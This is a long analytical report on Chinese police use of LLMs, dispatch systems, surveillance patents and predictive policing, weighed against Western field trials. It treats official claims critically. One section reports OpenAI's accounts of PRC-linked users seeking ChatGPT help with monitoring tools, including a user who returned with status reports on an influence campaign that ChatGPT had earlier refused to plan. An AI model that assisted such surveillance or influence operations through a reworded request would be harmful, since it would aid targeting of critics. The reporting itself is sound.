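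Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, judge that most police uses are still pilots and that DeepSeek mainly drafts documents and does other basic tasks. This is plausible, but the source they cite, a 2024 book by Minxin Pei, came out before DeepSeek's R1 model, so it can support only their other point, that local police still depend heavily on manpower. Lin (2025), of the People's Public Security University in Beijing, is more enthusiastic. In *How Does DeepSeek Empower the Modernization of Public Security Work*, Lin compares a traditional case of police work with a modern one and concludes that DeepSeek improves accuracy and service. Two cases are too few to separate the model's effect from the other differences between them. Ryan and colleagues add that both bureaus and suppliers have a motive to exaggerate.

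The central government encourages this work but wants some control over it. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the national planning agency, encourage government offices to use LLMs for paperwork and surveillance. They also urge lower levels of government to use the same systems as higher levels, which looks like an attempt to avoid repeating the fragmentation of the camera network. According to a summary by CSET, the guidelines don't specify how an office should choose a model.

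### Sorting calls and reports

The Shanghai traffic police describe how an LLM would sort incident reports. An officer types the name of a label, and the model writes a description of what belongs under it. The system applies the label to a batch of existing reports, and the officer checks the results, corrects the description and repeats the test until the labelling works. The system then labels new reports automatically and can write up the statistics with recommendations. An officer could, for example, create a label for delivery riders hit by opening car doors, which a standard form is unlikely to have a box for.

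This is a plan, though the bureau lists it among the first applications it wants. Officers do most of their checking before the label goes into use, so a later change in how people write reports could cause errors that nobody notices. A few wrong labels do little harm in monthly statistics.

The Guangzhou Municipal Government reports that its hotline for residents' complaints and suggestions, which now uses DeepSeek and other new technology, directs calls with 97 percent accuracy and has cut waiting times by 43 percent. These are the city's own figures, and the hotline isn't a police service. Misdirected calls do more harm on an emergency line, and one that received 10,000 calls a day would send 300 of them to the wrong place at the same accuracy.

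The errors might also affect some groups more than others. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) describes a way to test for this. The researchers gave 11 models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, call transcripts in English and Mandarin and asked for one of five priority levels. They used 15 pairs of scenarios and told the models to consider only the incident, so a difference in priority within a pair could reveal bias. Police could run such a test on their own system before using it to rank real calls.

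British researchers have tried LLMs on similar material. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), they searched three months of incident logs from one unit of a UK police force for signs of vulnerability that officers had described in their notes but that the form's fixed fields didn't capture. The researchers write that empirical evaluations of LLMs in criminal justice "remain limited", so evidence is short outside China too.

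LLMs may be more useful where there is too much material for people to read. In *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web*, Zhang (2026) reports on a model from the Criminal Investigation Police University of China. The dark web consists of sites that use encryption and anonymous routing to hide their users. The researchers built a system that logs in to these sites, compiles lists and downloads images despite defences against automated collection. Their model then translates and assesses the Chinese-language material. Investigators would still have to find out who wrote a suspicious post. This is published research by police scientists and doesn't show that ordinary forces use the model.

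### Answering questions

Some of the announced services are for the public. Police in Yongchuan, a district of Chongqing, used DeepSeek to build one that answers questions on WeChat. They sorted common enquiries into more than 100 types and compiled local police information with a telecoms company. According to Yongchuan's local newspaper, a resident who asks what to do about a blocked car receives the relevant law, the local rules, a draft text message to the other driver and the location of the nearest traffic police post. An officer told the paper in April 2025 that queues at the counters had fallen by nearly 40 percent. The article gives no figure for wrong answers.

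Officers also need a way to search databases without knowing how to write a query. Under the Shanghai plan, an officer could ask in everyday language how many lorries had accidents near schools last week. The model would work out the time, place and type of figure wanted and turn them into a formal query. The database would return the number, and the system would choose a suitable chart.

An officer's question can be ambiguous. "Near" could mean within 100 metres or within 500, and "last week" could mean the past seven days or Monday to Sunday. If the model doesn't show which meaning it used, the officer may get an accurate answer to a question they didn't ask. The bureau wants the system to record the steps of each analysis, which would let someone check the model's interpretation later. It would be safer to show the officer that interpretation before running the query.

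### Linking people, vehicles and money

Many useful links between records don't require a language model. The Shanghai traffic police want to catch lorry owners who pass the annual inspection without bringing in the lorry. Every day the system would list the lorries that had passed and look up their plates in roadside camera records. It would flag any lorry that no camera in the city had recorded on the day of its inspection, the day before or the day after. Another rule would flag a lorry that passed within seven days of failing at a different station. Anyone can check why the system flagged a vehicle, and an innocent explanation, such as a dirty number plate, is easy to look into.

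An LLM helps when the connection is buried in text. It could read a statement that mentions "my cousin's white van", extract the relationship and the vehicle, and pass them to a database. The platform in Weiyuan may do something like this, but the police there didn't explain what each part of their system does.

The same uncertainty surrounds the "AI police" of Kunshan, in Jiangsu province. Cao (2024), in *Rise of AI presents dual challenges on security front*, reports the local bureau's account of a fraud victim who lost 980,000 yuan. Officers sent the victim's statement to the analysis centre of the AI team, which traced the money within ten minutes. Police then stopped the transfer of 500,000 yuan and caught nine suspects. Speed matters in these cases because fraudsters move money on quickly.

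But the bureau released this account in October 2024, before DeepSeek-R1 existed, and Cao doesn't mention a language model. Tracing transfers between accounts is mainly a job for a database. OECD's *AI Police Deployed in Kunshan, China, Lead to Major Crime Busts* adds that the system helped break up a mobile gambling ring, with more than 20 arrests. According to the page, an AI program wrote that summary, so it is weak confirmation. The Kunshan cases are evidence that fast analysis of records can help police, but not that LLMs were responsible for the help.

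More ambitious projects pool records from different authorities. At an equipment exhibition in Beijing in June 2026, the Sichuan official Feng An described such work by the party commission that oversees the province's police, prosecutors and courts, but gave no results. According to Legal Daily's summary of his speech, the commission is combining the authorities' main case data with petitions (citizens' formal complaints to the government) to support risk warnings. A person who complained about a land dispute could therefore appear in the same system as criminal suspects.

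### Choosing whom to send

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the Construction of an Intelligent Agent for Precise Matching*, describe a dispatch system built around DeepSeek. All but one of the researchers work at Nanjing Police University, and Zhu works for the police in nearby Changzhou. In their design, the model reads the report of an incident and identifies its type, place, time and level of threat. The system then finds available officers and equipment and ranks the combinations with a formula:

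F = w₁A + w₂B + w₃C

A stands for response time, B for how well the officers and equipment match the incident, and C for workload. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the importance of each. The sum makes sense only if a faster arrival and a lighter workload get higher scores.

In an invented example, a man with a knife is threatening to hurt himself. Patrol 1 is closer, but patrol 2 has a trained negotiator. The weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

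| | Speed (A) | Match (B) | Spare capacity (C) | Total (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Patrol 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.71 |

The system would send patrol 2. If the model missed the threat of self-harm in the call, patrol 2's match might fall to 0.4 and its total to 0.56, and the system would send patrol 1 instead. The formula would have worked correctly both times, so a dispatcher who saw only the ranking couldn't tell that the model had misread the call.

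Ma and colleagues claim significant advantages for their system but report no trial, response times or error rate. A provincial programme for student innovation paid for the work. The paper is best read as a proposal, and it doesn't show that Changzhou's police dispatch officers this way. The system would send the chosen plan to officers' devices, and the researchers describe no step where a dispatcher approves it. They acknowledge that poor data could distort the matching and that the decisions need to be easier to explain and to trace for legal purposes.

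Shanghai's traffic police plan to give people a larger role. Their system would extract the main facts from an incident report, match them to a decision tree and propose a response, including where to send officers. Staff could view, edit and confirm the response, and the system would log every change and learn from it. This could correct the system's mistakes, but it could also lead the system to copy officers' bad habits.

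### Drafting documents

Drafting is probably the most common use, if Cheung and Lau are right. They report that police are testing DeepSeek for writing incident reports and combining case data. The officer supplies notes or records, the model writes the text, and the officer corrects it. Shanghai's traffic police plan to automate analysis reports early on and leave official documents and staff rosters to the last stage.

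AI drafting may save less time than it seems to, because somebody still has to read the draft. *No Man's Hand* (Adams and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with an American police department in which AI assistance did not help officers write reports faster. The experiment tested one English-language product, so newer models or different forms might give better results.

### The accounts OpenAI banned

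Some evidence comes from the American company OpenAI, which in October 2025 described several people it had banned from ChatGPT who were apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), one user wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe". The tool would supposedly scan X, Facebook, YouTube and other platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The user said the tool was for a government client.

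Another user asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". It would compare travel bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people it classed as high-risk were travelling. Others asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organisers.

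OpenAI could see what these people typed, but it could not establish whether any Chinese authority had used either monitoring tool, or what technology the travel warning system would have run on. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring itself. The company calls its evidence a "limited snapshot" of individuals' activity, not of large-scale adoption by institutions. It also has an interest in the story, since it competes with Chinese developers and contrasts its "democratic AI" with theirs. But the requests are specific enough to show that somebody was preparing such proposals.

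A later case is better corroborated and is the clearest example of someone linked to the Chinese police using an LLM. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports mentioned hundreds of staff and the use of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen on local computers. ChatGPT had refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, but the user later returned with a report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators found matching hashtags and memes online, most of which had attracted almost no attention.

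### How a false fact gets into a file

An LLM writes words that are likely given its training and the text it has received. If a report would normally give the time an officer arrived but the notes don't include it, the model may invent a plausible time that reads just like the real details.

A common remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of trusted documents, gives the model the relevant passages and tells it to base its answer on them. Shanghai's traffic police plan to do this. The best measurements of how well it works come from legal research. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put about 200 questions to commercial retrieval tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Between 17 and 33 percent of the answers contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. These results show that a model can misread a genuine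 document, but they aren't error rates for Chinese police in 2026, because the researchers tested products from 2024 and chose some questions to be difficult.

Such an error has already affected a police decision in Britain. In late 2025 West Midlands Police supported banning fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. Its intelligence report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable told Members of Parliament in January 2026 that the mistake had come from Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The error came to light because journalists and politicians were examining the ban closely, and few entries in a police file get that attention.

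Even a low error rate adds up over a long document. Suppose a report contains 20 facts and the model gets each one wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. If an officer catches four out of five errors, about 4 percent of reports still contain one. A bureau that produces 1,000 reports a day would file about 40 with at least one false fact.

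Linking a record to the wrong person can do more damage than getting a detail wrong. Hundreds of thousands of people in China are called Zhang Wei. Their identity numbers differ, but a witness statement may contain only the name. If the model attaches the statement to the wrong man, every later search for him will bring it up. Another model may then include it in a summary, and an officer may take the summary as a second source when it only repeats the first mistake.

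The authorities' main safeguard is human review. The Shanghai plan, which is still only a list of requirements, would have officers confirm labels and response plans, and would send applications to a person when automatic checks are inconclusive. It would also give staff different levels of access and log what they do. The plan also calls for speech recognition and an LLM to spot officers who break the rules during enforcement, which could protect the public. Yongchuan's police keep their data on a local network, which helps keep it confidential but does not improve accuracy.

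Review also depends on whether people feel free to disagree with the machine. Ryan and colleagues describe a system for prosecutors in Shanghai that recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than the model has to explain why and submit a form for approval, so agreeing is easier. In Xinjiang, early versions of the predictive platform wrongly classed some people as high-risk, and police were ordered to follow it without question.

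## Can these systems forecast crime, accidents or protests?

Statistical models can forecast which streets are more likely to have a burglary or a crash, though the chance on any one street and day is small. The evidence that software can forecast protests or an individual's actions is much weaker. Olcott reports no forecast of a street crime or an accident, and nearly all the alerts she lists are for things a camera can already see. Anyone arguing that Chinese policing is predictive therefore needs evidence from other systems.

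### Where the next burglary is likely

Place-based forecasting starts with police records of past incidents. The software divides a city into small squares, estimates the risk of a crime in each square over the next shift or day, and ranks them. Officers then patrol the highest-ranked squares.

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe one of the best-documented versions. They adapted a model that seismologists use for earthquakes and aftershocks, because one burglary often leads to others nearby. For each square the model calculates

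λ = μ + Σ θωe^(−ωt)

Here λ is the expected number of crimes per day and μ is the square's usual level, estimated from the past 365 days. Each earlier crime in the square adds an amount that shrinks with t, the number of days since it happened. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades.

In an invented example, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. Square A has a usual level of 0.020 crimes a day and no recent crime. Square B has a usual level of only 0.010, but a burglary there yesterday adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or 0.018. B's total is 0.028, so the patrol goes there first, even though the chance of a crime there that day is less than 3 percent. A week after the burglary, the addition has shrunk to just under 0.010, and A is narrowly ahead again.

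Police in Suzhou adopted predictive policing in 2013, and companies in the city still work on it. *Research on the Analysis and Prediction of Police Situation Trends* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies the incidents that people report to the police. Three of the four researchers work for the Suzhou branch of iFlytek, an AI company best known for speech recognition. The paper uses time series models, which find repeating patterns in past numbers, such as busy Friday nights, and extend them into the future. According to the abstract, which gives no error rate, practical use showed that the method helps police allocate officers efficiently.

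The claim is believable, since the volume of calls follows routines. But a duty sergeant can guess that this Friday will resemble the last one. If last Friday brought 120 calls and this one brings 126, the guess is off by six, and a model that is off by five hardly changes how many officers the station needs. To show that the software adds anything, the researchers would have to compare its forecasts with such guesses over many weeks.

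Some methods that police describe as predictive only locate existing crime. In 2017, police in Zhongshan, Guangdong, began combining wastewater analysis with water and electricity records to find hotspots of drug crime. By 2019 this had led to 341 arrests in 45 investigations. Drug residue in a sewer shows what people have already taken, so the method, though apparently useful, is a form of detection.

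### What happened in field trials

Mohler and colleagues tested their model with the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day in three police divisions, the software and a crime analyst each marked 20 squares, 150 metres on a side, for every 12-hour shift. Officers then received one of the two maps, chosen at random. The maps looked the same, and neither officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. Officers patrolled the squares when they had time. The trial covered 510 days, counting each division's days separately.

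The researchers measured accuracy with "silent tests", in which officers did not have the forecasts. In Kent, England, patrols received no forecasts at all. Between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime happened in the squares the software chose as in those the analysts chose, which is good evidence that the software ranked places better than experienced staff did.

The effect of the patrols is harder to interpret because two sources describe it differently. According to the paper, patrols that followed the software reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent "as a function of patrol time". On days when patrols followed analysts' maps, the effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews such studies, gives the 7.4 percent as the reduction compared with analysts' maps, per thousand minutes of patrol. By the paper's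 figures, the software's advantage over those maps is roughly four percentage points or a little more.

The draw also didn't decide how long officers spent in the squares. Officers had more free time on quiet days, so longer patrols would have coincided with lower crime even if patrolling had no effect. This should have affected both kinds of day, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than either figure alone. Two of the researchers, Mohler and Brantingham, helped found PredPol, which sold the software, so they had an interest in a good result.

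An experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, was less encouraging. RAND evaluated it over seven months in 2012. Police staff estimated the risk of property crime on each block. Three districts received maps of the riskiest blocks, and three others received maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for extra operations. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) reports no statistical evidence of a benefit.

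With only six districts, the RAND trial could have detected only a large effect, so its result doesn't prove that forecasting is useless. Police in the control districts also sent extra patrols to high-crime areas, so the two strategies may have differed little in practice. The RAND researchers called the forecasts useful but "not truly predictive". According to a National Institute of Justice summary, they advised that later trials check, among other things, whether officers using forecast maps go to different places than officers using ordinary maps of recent crime.

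In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues later compared telling officers about the areas in a forecast with assigning a dedicated car to those areas. Areas assigned a marked car had 31 percent fewer property crimes than expected, but so few crimes occurred in such small areas that the difference could be due to chance. Telling officers about the areas had no clear benefit. The patrol car may therefore matter more than the algorithm. The US National Academies of Sciences had already concluded in 2018 that predictive policing was hard to distinguish from sending patrols to known hotspots.

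The worst result came from Plainfield, New Jersey. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup compared 23,631 forecasts that PredPol's software made in 2018 with the crimes later reported. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below half a percent. The rate for burglaries was about 0.1 percent.

Forecasts of rare events are nearly always wrong in this sense, so that figure is less damaging than it would be for an alarm. If a randomly chosen square had a crime of the predicted type only 0.1 percent of the time, a success rate of 0.4 percent would still be four times better than chance. The Markup's check shows that an officer sent to a predicted square will almost never find the predicted crime, but it doesn't show how the software compares with an analyst or a random choice. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed in 2023.

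### Chicago's list of people

Person-based forecasting ranks people instead of places. The software assigns each person points for facts such as earlier arrests or known associates, adds up the points and gives the police a list of the people with the highest totals.

Chicago's police tried this in 2013 with a list of 426 people they considered most at risk of involvement in gun violence. The ranking depended heavily on whether people arrested alongside them had later been killed. Some research supported this approach, since shootings do spread through social networks. But when the RAND team that had studied Shreveport's programme evaluated the list, it found that people on it were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting than similar people who weren't, though they were more likely to be arrested for one. Officers had little guidance on how to help the people named, and the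 researchers suspected that some had used the list to look for suspects.

Only three of Chicago's 405 murder victims over the following year were on the list, so even perfect protection for everyone on it would have saved few lives. The city later expanded the scoring to almost 400,000 people, which covered more future victims but was much less useful for deciding where officers should focus. The police abandoned the programme in 2019, and the city's inspector general soon afterwards criticised the scores as unreliable.

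### How patrols can confirm their own forecasts

Crime records depend partly on where the police look. Suppose two neighbourhoods, A and B, each have 100 drug offences a month. Residents report ten in each, and a patrol finds another 30 wherever it goes. If A starts with one more recorded offence than B, the software sends the patrol to A. By the end of the month, A has 40 new records and B has ten, so the software keeps sending the patrol to A. After a year, A has 480 new records and B has 120, although both had the same number of offences.

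Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated the problem in 2016 by running PredPol's algorithm on drug records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to poorer areas and areas with more Black residents, although health surveys suggested that drug use was spread more evenly across the city.

The effect is weaker for crimes that victims report. Mohler and colleagues forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and most victims of these crimes call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Police in Los Angeles made more arrests in the squares where the software predicted crime, but the higher crime rate there would explain the increase.

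A successful patrol can also make a correct forecast appear wrong, because if burglars see a police car and leave, police record no burglary. The silent tests in Los Angeles and Kent matter for this reason. A Chinese police force that wanted to know whether its forecasts worked would likewise have to withhold some of them from its officers.

Cameras create a similar loop. A district with software that reports every gathering will soon have more recorded gatherings than a district without it, and a forecast based on those records will support installing more cameras there. Each warning about a person can lead to a visit, and each visit adds another entry to that person's file. *The Logical Approach and Risk Regulation of Predictive Policing*, from the law school of Southeast University in Nanjing, lists discrimination through algorithmic bias among the risks of predictive policing, although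 it also describes the method as a main source of police intelligence.

### Accidents

Road accidents are easier to forecast than crimes in one respect, because nobody plans them and drivers don't change their route to outwit the police. The alert for erratic driving detects something already happening, whereas a forecast would be a warning to police on Monday that a particular junction will be unusually dangerous on Friday evening.

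Most models combine how many vehicles use a road with how dangerous that type of road is, then adjust for conditions such as rain or darkness. Engineers often blend the result with the road's own accident record:

estimate = w × model's figure + (1 − w) × recorded figure

The weight w is higher when the local record is short or erratic. Suppose the model expects four crashes a year at a junction of this kind, the junction had ten last year, and w is 0.6. The estimate for next year is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4. The formula treats part of last year's total as bad luck. If the police install a camera and crashes fall to six, they may credit the camera with a drop that would probably have happened anyway.

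A model can predict where crashes will happen much more reliably than the hour they will happen. At 6.4 crashes a year, the chance of one in an average hour is about 1 in 1,400. If heavy rain in the rush hour triples that chance, it is still only about 1 in 460. That is far too low for an alarm, but high enough to justify a lower speed limit or to decide where a patrol car should wait.

Shanghai's traffic police plan to use AI for this kind of analysis. Chen Longbiao of Xiamen University holds a Chinese patent, dated August 2025, on identifying accident hotspots from crowd-sourced location data. A hotspot is a place where accidents have clustered in the past. Identifying one becomes a forecast when the police assume that the pattern will continue, which is usually reasonable for a badly designed junction.

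The camera upgrade could improve such forecasts by measuring traffic and speed on more roads. Software could also count near misses, which are far more frequent than crashes and would reveal a dangerous junction sooner. This benefit is plausible but still needs testing. Olcott writes that the existing network has helped improve road safety and the response to fires and floods, but she gives no figures.

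The ministry's own statistics are also little help in judging whether these systems can forecast accidents. According to Xinhua's *China sees 25.7-pct drop in criminal cases in 2024* (2025), China had gone 63 months without a major road accident. That run began in 2019, well before the current upgrade, and the worst accidents are too rare for their absence to be much evidence that a forecasting model works.

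### The Fujian Police Academy's patent

In December 2025, the Fujian Police Academy, which is under the provincial government, published the clearest Chinese design for anticipating protests. According to the China Media Project, the proposed system would work in four steps.

1. Sound sensors, cameras and official reports feed data to an AI model.
2. The model looks for an abnormal build-up of people.
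3. If the build-up appears to be a "potential mass incident", the system flags it and warns the police.
4. If the system overlooks an incident, it reviews the video and sound recordings to improve its detection in future.

Calling a crowd a potential mass incident is a forecast, but the system can make it only once people have arrived. Suppose factory workers agree one evening to protest over unpaid wages. Twenty of them stand at the gate at 8:00 the next morning, 60 by 8:20, and at 8:30 they start chanting. A warning at 8:20 gives the police ten minutes' notice of the chanting. The microphones and cameras at the gate could not have picked up the decision the workers had made about 12 hours earlier.

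The last step could make the system better or worse. It trains the model on incidents it missed, and the China Media Project mentions no similar review of false alarms. A model trained only on its misses will raise alerts more and more readily. False alarms are also hard to identify, because if police disperse a harmless crowd after a warning, the warning may be recorded as a correct prediction.

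Another Chinese patent document, *Event stream monitoring and early warning method*, describes software that analyses video of a crowd in two parallel ways and issues one of four levels of warning. It treats the crowd's movement rather like the flow of a fluid. That suits detecting the danger of a crush, which depends on how people are moving, but it wouldn't reveal why they had come.

Location records could provide an earlier warning. Chinese inventors have proposed tracking the members of a known group to see whether they are converging. If the average distance between them is eight kilometres at noon, five at one o'clock and two at two o'clock, a straight line through those figures suggests that they will meet at about 2:40. This is a real forecast, but it works only for people the police are already tracking, and it can't distinguish a protest from friends meeting for lunch.

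Forecasting protests days ahead is possible in some countries. From 2012 a US-funded system called EMBERS used news, social media, food prices and other public data to forecast civil unrest in Latin America, often about a week in advance. Many protests there are easy to anticipate because organisers announce them. Chinese organisers can't safely announce theirs, and censors remove many of the posts that such a system would need. Police can obtain private data instead, but a small protest over wages that a dozen colleagues arrange in person may leave no trace.

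Chinese police researchers also study online anger. *Risk Early Warning for Police-Related Online Public Opinion Based on Deep Learning*, by Wang, Guan and three others, all at the China People's Police University, aims to give early warning when online discussion of the police becomes a risk to "social stability". Forecasts of how a discussion will spread are easier to test than forecasts of protests, because researchers can count the posts. But popular complaints about police officers seldom lead to street protests.

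### Proposals to score individuals

Other patents concern people before they have joined any crowd. The Southwest University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing designed a system for petitioners. Cameras and noise sensors in the places where petitioners meet officials would look for heightened emotion and warn the police. The system also takes account of what its designers call "Life Observations". According to the China Media Project, a person counts as high risk for

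- posting inflammatory comments on social media more than three times in a month
- having no steady job for over a year, or no social security
- being homeless
- not leaving home for seven days or more

A sensor can detect a raised voice in a government office, even if it can't tell anger from poor hearing. The life observations are used instead to forecast what a person may do later. The China Media Project reports no data behind their specific thresholds. To justify the seven-day limit, for example, researchers would have to follow many petitioners and compare how many later became violent among those who stayed indoors for a week and those who didn't. People may also stay home because they are ill, and can lose their jobs because of long petitions.

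Guizhou Normal University proposed in an August 2025 patent to use OpenAI's GPT models as the "core reasoning tool" for predicting "social governance incidents". The model would receive reports about a person's "personality traits", "long-term emotional states" and exposure to "negative cultural influences", as well as any criminal record, drug use, serious mental illness or family conflict. The patent doesn't specify how anyone would collect information about cultural influences.

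An LLM can easily turn such a profile into a convincing explanation of why somebody is dangerous. But unless researchers compare its ratings with what people later do, nobody knows whether "high risk" means one chance in ten or one in 100,000. Because violence is rare, the second is much more likely. Olcott cites experts who attribute the recent street attacks to a mental health crisis worsened by the weak economy and the pandemic lockdowns. Millions of people have lived through the same conditions without harming anyone, so police can't identify an attacker from them.

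Neither proposal shows that police use such a system. An inventor can apply for a patent without building the product, and examiners check whether an idea is new and workable, not whether its forecasts are accurate. The Guizhou design also faces a practical obstacle because OpenAI has blocked users in China since 2024, although businesses there can still reach its models through Microsoft's cloud service. The China Media Project thinks Chinese models are more likely to be used, partly because sending such data to a foreign company risks leaks. It also found proposals from Henan for tracking "focus groups" that include migrant workers and parolees, and from a telecoms company in Zhejiang for forecasting "social risks" from the location of people's phones. So many similar designs indicate what inventors expect officials to want. The China Media Project also concludes that institutions are already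 building AI into grassroots surveillance, but that claim needs evidence other than patents.

The Associated Press (2025) reports that American technology has already helped Chinese police grade virtually the entire Uyghur population of Xinjiang, but the scale of the grading does not show that the grades were accurate.

People also change their behaviour when they know what the software is designed to detect. In 2022 The New York Times described the case of Zhang Yuqiao, a 74-year-old petitioner seeking compensation for the torture of his parents during the Cultural Revolution. He used to avoid the authorities by staying off the main roads to Beijing, but by 2022 he was switching off his phones, paying in cash and buying train tickets to places he didn't intend to visit. A model trained on his earlier journeys would then be given false data, and the people most determined to protest will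 take the most trouble to produce it. The newspaper called the new technologies "largely unproven".

### A company that tried to predict dissent

Barnes (2026) reported in The New York Times on 1 June 2026, in *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk*, that a company had tried to build a tool for predicting dissent but had struggled while American export restrictions limited its access to chips. The article covered new research from Vanderbilt University, *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026).

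They examined leaked files from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's system for censoring and monitoring the internet. The files include minutes and progress reports from the company's research teams. Geedge was exploring whether LLMs could combine people's browsing, movements and social ties into profiles of individuals it considered "harmful". According to NE Herald, a news site that summarised the newspaper's report, this work began in 2024 and also covered the films people watched and the books they read. Benson told The New York Times that the team was "trying to predict what citizens might do next and with whom".

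This is much better evidence of intent than a patent, because the documents were internal and the company had no reason to impress anyone with them. In the latest files, from 2024, researchers also describe a difficulty they call "GPU limitations", a shortage of the processors that run large models. They then put more effort into knowledge graphs, an older technique that stores known links, such as which phone belongs to whom and who has called whom. They also looked for ways to get more out of their Nvidia A800 chips, including a two-stage method of adapting a model to their data.

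A knowledge graph can quickly show an officer all of a suspect's contacts but doesn't estimate what any of them will do, so the change of method moved the project away from forecasting. Benson and Goldstein infer that the export controls slowed Geedge, and the timing supports this. But the company may also have chosen knowledge graphs because they were cheaper or because the language models gave poor results. Benson and Goldstein use the case to argue for stricter controls, which gives them a reason to emphasise the chips.

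They begin by writing that AI "is now closing that gap" between collecting data and using it. Later they acknowledge that current capabilities "remain unclear" and that accuracy may be weaker than the designers hope. The second statement fits their evidence better. More and better chips would let Geedge profile more people, and cheaper models have appeared since 2024. But neither would supply the data most needed to forecast dissent: a large number of past cases with known outcomes, including those of people who fitted the profile and did nothing.

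### Did AI cut crime by 12.8 percent?

Chinese police recorded 12.8 percent fewer criminal cases in 2025 than in 2024. In Beijing Review, Ji Jing links this fall to AI, which she calls "a main driver" of China's growing safety. The fall is probably real. Yang's *Nation's crime rate touched record low last year* (2026) reports that the number of cases was the lowest since the turn of the century. The Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Data shifts highlight nation's rule of law advances* (2026) also reports that arrests fell by 11.7 percent and prosecutions by 13.9 percent. Whether AI caused the fall in crime is less certain.

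Most of the drop in crime between 2023 and 2025 came before DeepSeek reached police stations and Hikvision launched its large models, so the timing doesn't suggest that the new technology caused it. Criminal cases fell by 25.7 percent in 2024, according to Xinhua, twice as fast as in 2025. For every 100 cases police recorded in 2023, they recorded about 74 in 2024 and 65 in 2025. Hikvision's sales to public bodies also shrank in 2025, so few cities can have had the upgraded cameras for long enough to affect a national total.

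Yang reports a fall of 21.2 percent in offences such as theft, robbery and fraud, and 40.7 percent in abductions, but only 4.7 percent in serious violent crime, the category that includes the attacks that worried Beijing in 2024.

The crackdown on fraud is another possible explanation for the fall in crime. In July 2023 Chinese police began a campaign against telephone and online fraud gangs in northern Myanmar, and by the end of 2024 they had taken custody of more than 49,000 suspects. Xinhua's *China records 12.8% drip in criminal cases* (2026) reports that Myanmar sent back more than 7,600 others from the Myawaddy region in 2025. Closing a fraud compound can prevent thousands of offences without street cameras. Technology probably helped, because the police and their partners have blocked nearly seven billion fraudulent calls since 2021. This is the best argument for Ji's claim, but the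 blocking began years before the current AI systems and has little to do with cameras.

Changes in how the authorities handle minor offences could also lower the number of criminal cases. Minor crimes made up 85.2 percent of the cases prosecutors concluded in 2025, according to Shan (2026), and official policy is to treat minor offences leniently and serious ones severely. If police handle more shoplifting as an administrative matter, criminal cases fall even if just as many people steal. But in 2024, administrative public security cases stayed roughly level while criminal cases fell by a quarter. A large shift from criminal to administrative cases should have raised the administrative figure, so reclassification is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

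Crime also fell in places with different policies.

| Place | Measure | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Criminal cases | −12.8% |
| Mainland China | Serious violent crime | −4.7% |
| Hong Kong | All recorded crime | −5.9% |
| Hong Kong | Violent crime | −15.9% |
| United States | Violent crime rate | −9.7% |

The Hong Kong figures come from the Hong Kong government's *Law and order situation in Hong Kong in 2025*. The American figure comes from Axios' *FBI* (2026), which describes it as the largest annual drop since national estimates began in 1936. The definitions differ, so readers can't use the table to rank the three places, but it shows that violent crime can fall sharply without China's camera upgrade. Police in Hong Kong and the United States also use AI, which makes it even harder to isolate any one system's contribution.

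A useful test would compare districts that differ only in whether they have the new system. Suppose the ministry picked 40 similar districts and drew lots to choose 20 for an early upgrade. Over the next year, thefts fell from 10,000 in each group to 8,500 in the upgraded districts and 8,800 in the others. Police in the upgraded districts could announce a 15 percent fall, but 12 points of it would have happened anyway, so the upgrade might explain only three. The ministry would also have to survey residents about thefts they had suffered, because better cameras can increase the number of crimes recorded. Local governments already buy at different times as money allows, so drawing lots for the order would cost very little.

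## Who is most exposed, and what limits does the law set?

Alert software that applies the same rule to everyone can still send police to some people far more often than to others. How often depends largely on how long a person spends in front of cameras, whether their ordinary behaviour matches what the software flags, and what the police already have on file about them.

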